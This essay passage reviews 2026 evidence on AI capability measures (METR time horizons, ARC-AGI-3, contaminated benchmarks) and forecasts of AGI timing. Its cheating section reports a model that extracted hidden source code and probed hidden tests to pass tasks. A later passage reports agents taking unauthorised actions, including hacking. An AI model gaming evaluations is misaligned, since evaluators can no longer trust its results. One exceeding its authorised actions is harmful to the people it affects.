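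Some of that acceleration may come from measuring ability by task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models of early 2024 had horizons of only a few minutes, so their successors could improve quickly across this easy range. But the easy range cannot explain the growth between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, which were both beyond it. Between those two models, the horizon grew about twelvefold in a year, doubling about every 100 days.

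METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that the strongest models fail. None of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. In January, only 31 were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated".

Because there are so few hard tasks, the shape of the curve strongly affects the result, and a model can get a shorter horizon by doing strictly better. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length.

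### How much cheating can change the answer

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

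| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as failure may penalise a model that could have done the work honestly, and discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

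### From test tasks to ordinary work

A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. METR's tasks require no knowledge of a particular organisation or cooperation with colleagues. The people METR times resemble new hires, so an employee who already knows the code could be much quicker.

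Horizons also vary greatly by kind of work. They are about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR's January note puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's attempt to test a wider range of research work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report of the results. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Test design still improved, with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reaching "borderline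 above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from AI companies show a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, using figures the companies published on their employees' use of AI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. By his estimate, projections that extend METR's trend to newer models are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

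Part of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. Naam notes that an expert may do a task up to ten times faster than the people METR times, so the same work counts as a much shorter task inside an AI laboratory. Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon is about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, which is close to what the difference in expertise could explain. But OpenAI's staff were using newer models by then, and Naam finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. This slower growth is the more serious problem for extrapolating METR's curve to ordinary work.

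### Learning unfamiliar games

METR's tasks mostly test skills that models already have. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to testing whether a system can acquire new ones, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires. Each environment is a small game on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions. The agent must work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, who can solve every environment.

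The foundation tests systems on games it keeps private. At the launch in March, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper. The foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra's score came from using the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. This harness is the same for all developers' models. With a different harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory of the game, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

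The difference between the two September scores is not a gain over time, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. This difference does suggest that much of Astra's difficulty on the standard harness came from having to keep track of a long game. The higher score is also relevant if a general learner includes the software around the network and that software would help with other kinds of task.

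Either figure is strong evidence that a trained system can learn something new while in use. It is weaker evidence of general learning, because the games resemble one another and developers can prepare their systems on similar ones. A system can also score well while forgetting everything between games, so a high score does not show that it can accumulate skills over years.

### Contaminated and faulty tests

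Landgrebe and Smith argue that high benchmark scores do not establish general ability, because many benchmarks are compromised. One problem is contamination, in which test questions or answers get into a model's training data. When researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the missing text, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method detects contamination reliably in every setting.

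In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the coding benchmark SWE-bench. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable than it is, while memorized solutions make it look more capable.

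SWE-bench Pro includes private code that is less likely to be in training data. When it was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro's problems are also longer and harder, so training-data contamination explains only part of the difference.

They attribute such failures to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. For example, some developers privately entered many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and published only the best result.

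Landgrebe and Smith accept that faulty tests do not prove machines incapable, but they predict that machines will fail tests built from hidden, continually renewed tasks. Results on hidden tasks so far give this prediction little support. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, and leaving out the public ones generally changes a model's 50% horizon by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6's horizon, however, falls from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model did very well on a few public tasks about making programs run better. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

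Keeping tasks private does not stop developers from training on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original set took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could therefore improve its result by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. ARC-AGI-3 is harder for Landgrebe and Smith's argument to accommodate because the rules of its games are hidden too. They could answer that each game still has fixed rules, unlike the non-ergodic world in which people live. On that view, a test would count against their argument only if its environment changed in ways its designers had not planned, and such a test would be very hard to score.

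### Whether the results favour one school

Several schools make no prediction that these results could contradict. The mathematics of universal induction describes ideal learners without implying any particular score for a language model. The arguments from evolution and brain emulation concern what people can build, not how soon today's networks should learn a game. Ability has risen with effective compute, as forecasters who rely on computing trends would expect, but many other things also rose steadily in those years.

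The results count more against the strongest claims that today's networks lack something essential. If such networks could only recombine familiar material, Astra should have done badly at hidden games. Hawkins and Byrnes could still point to the poor results on physical tasks and the lack of evidence about learning that lasts for years.

If scaling up text predictors matters most, ability should improve across many subjects together, whereas if learning from experience through rewards matters most, ability should improve fastest where a computer can check the result. The rapid gains in programming and mathematics, and the slower ones in judgement, fit the second pattern better. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, likewise attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable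 share of spending on computation.

The leading systems combine large-scale training on text with training on rewards, so the evidence cannot settle which method produces general skill. A defender of scaling can say that rewards only bring out what a large network has already learned from text. A more useful test would be to train one large network with rewards only on checkable tasks, then measure how much it improved at work such as choosing a research question. A large improvement would suggest that rewards can build general skill, and a small one would suggest that each kind of judgement needs its own source of feedback.

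### Working alone and choosing goals

All these tests measure only part of what engineers mean by autonomy. METR's tests give the agent a goal and leave it to choose subgoals and correct its mistakes. In ARC-AGI-3, the designers also choose the goal, but the agent has to discover it. Neither shows whether a system could set its own ultimate goals, which Totschnig's definition of full autonomy requires.

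In 2026, AI agents also took unauthorised actions outside such tests, including some that led to widely reported hacking incidents. These actions show that agents can pursue subgoals nobody gave them and get around obstacles without help. They do not show how reliably agents can do so, because people hear about successful break-ins but seldom learn how many attempts failed. They also do not show that an agent had adopted a new ultimate goal, since an agent can break a rule to achieve the goal it was given, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden code to pass a task.

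### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of human-level AI differ partly because they concern different events. This is true of the estimates of 2047 and 2116 that Aguilera Briones cites, which come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project forecasts an automated coder, which could replace the entire programming staff of a company trying to build AGI.

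| Forecaster | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Full automation of every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | 2028 to 2050, depending on one assumption |

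The institute's dates are later than they look because its experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of them would agree AGI exists before 2100. A typical expert therefore puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40%. The wide range for the AI Futures Project comes from METR's January note, which explains that the model is very sensitive to whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, on which there is little data.

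Forecasters in surveys and tournaments have tended to underestimate AI progress. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

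The AI Futures Project's record is harder to judge. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario, because METR found AI research at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before. METR warns in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check that finding.

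Both assessments could be right. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people remained in control of the research, and much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant. An assistant that often fails at long tasks can still save researchers a lot of time if they catch its mistakes easily.
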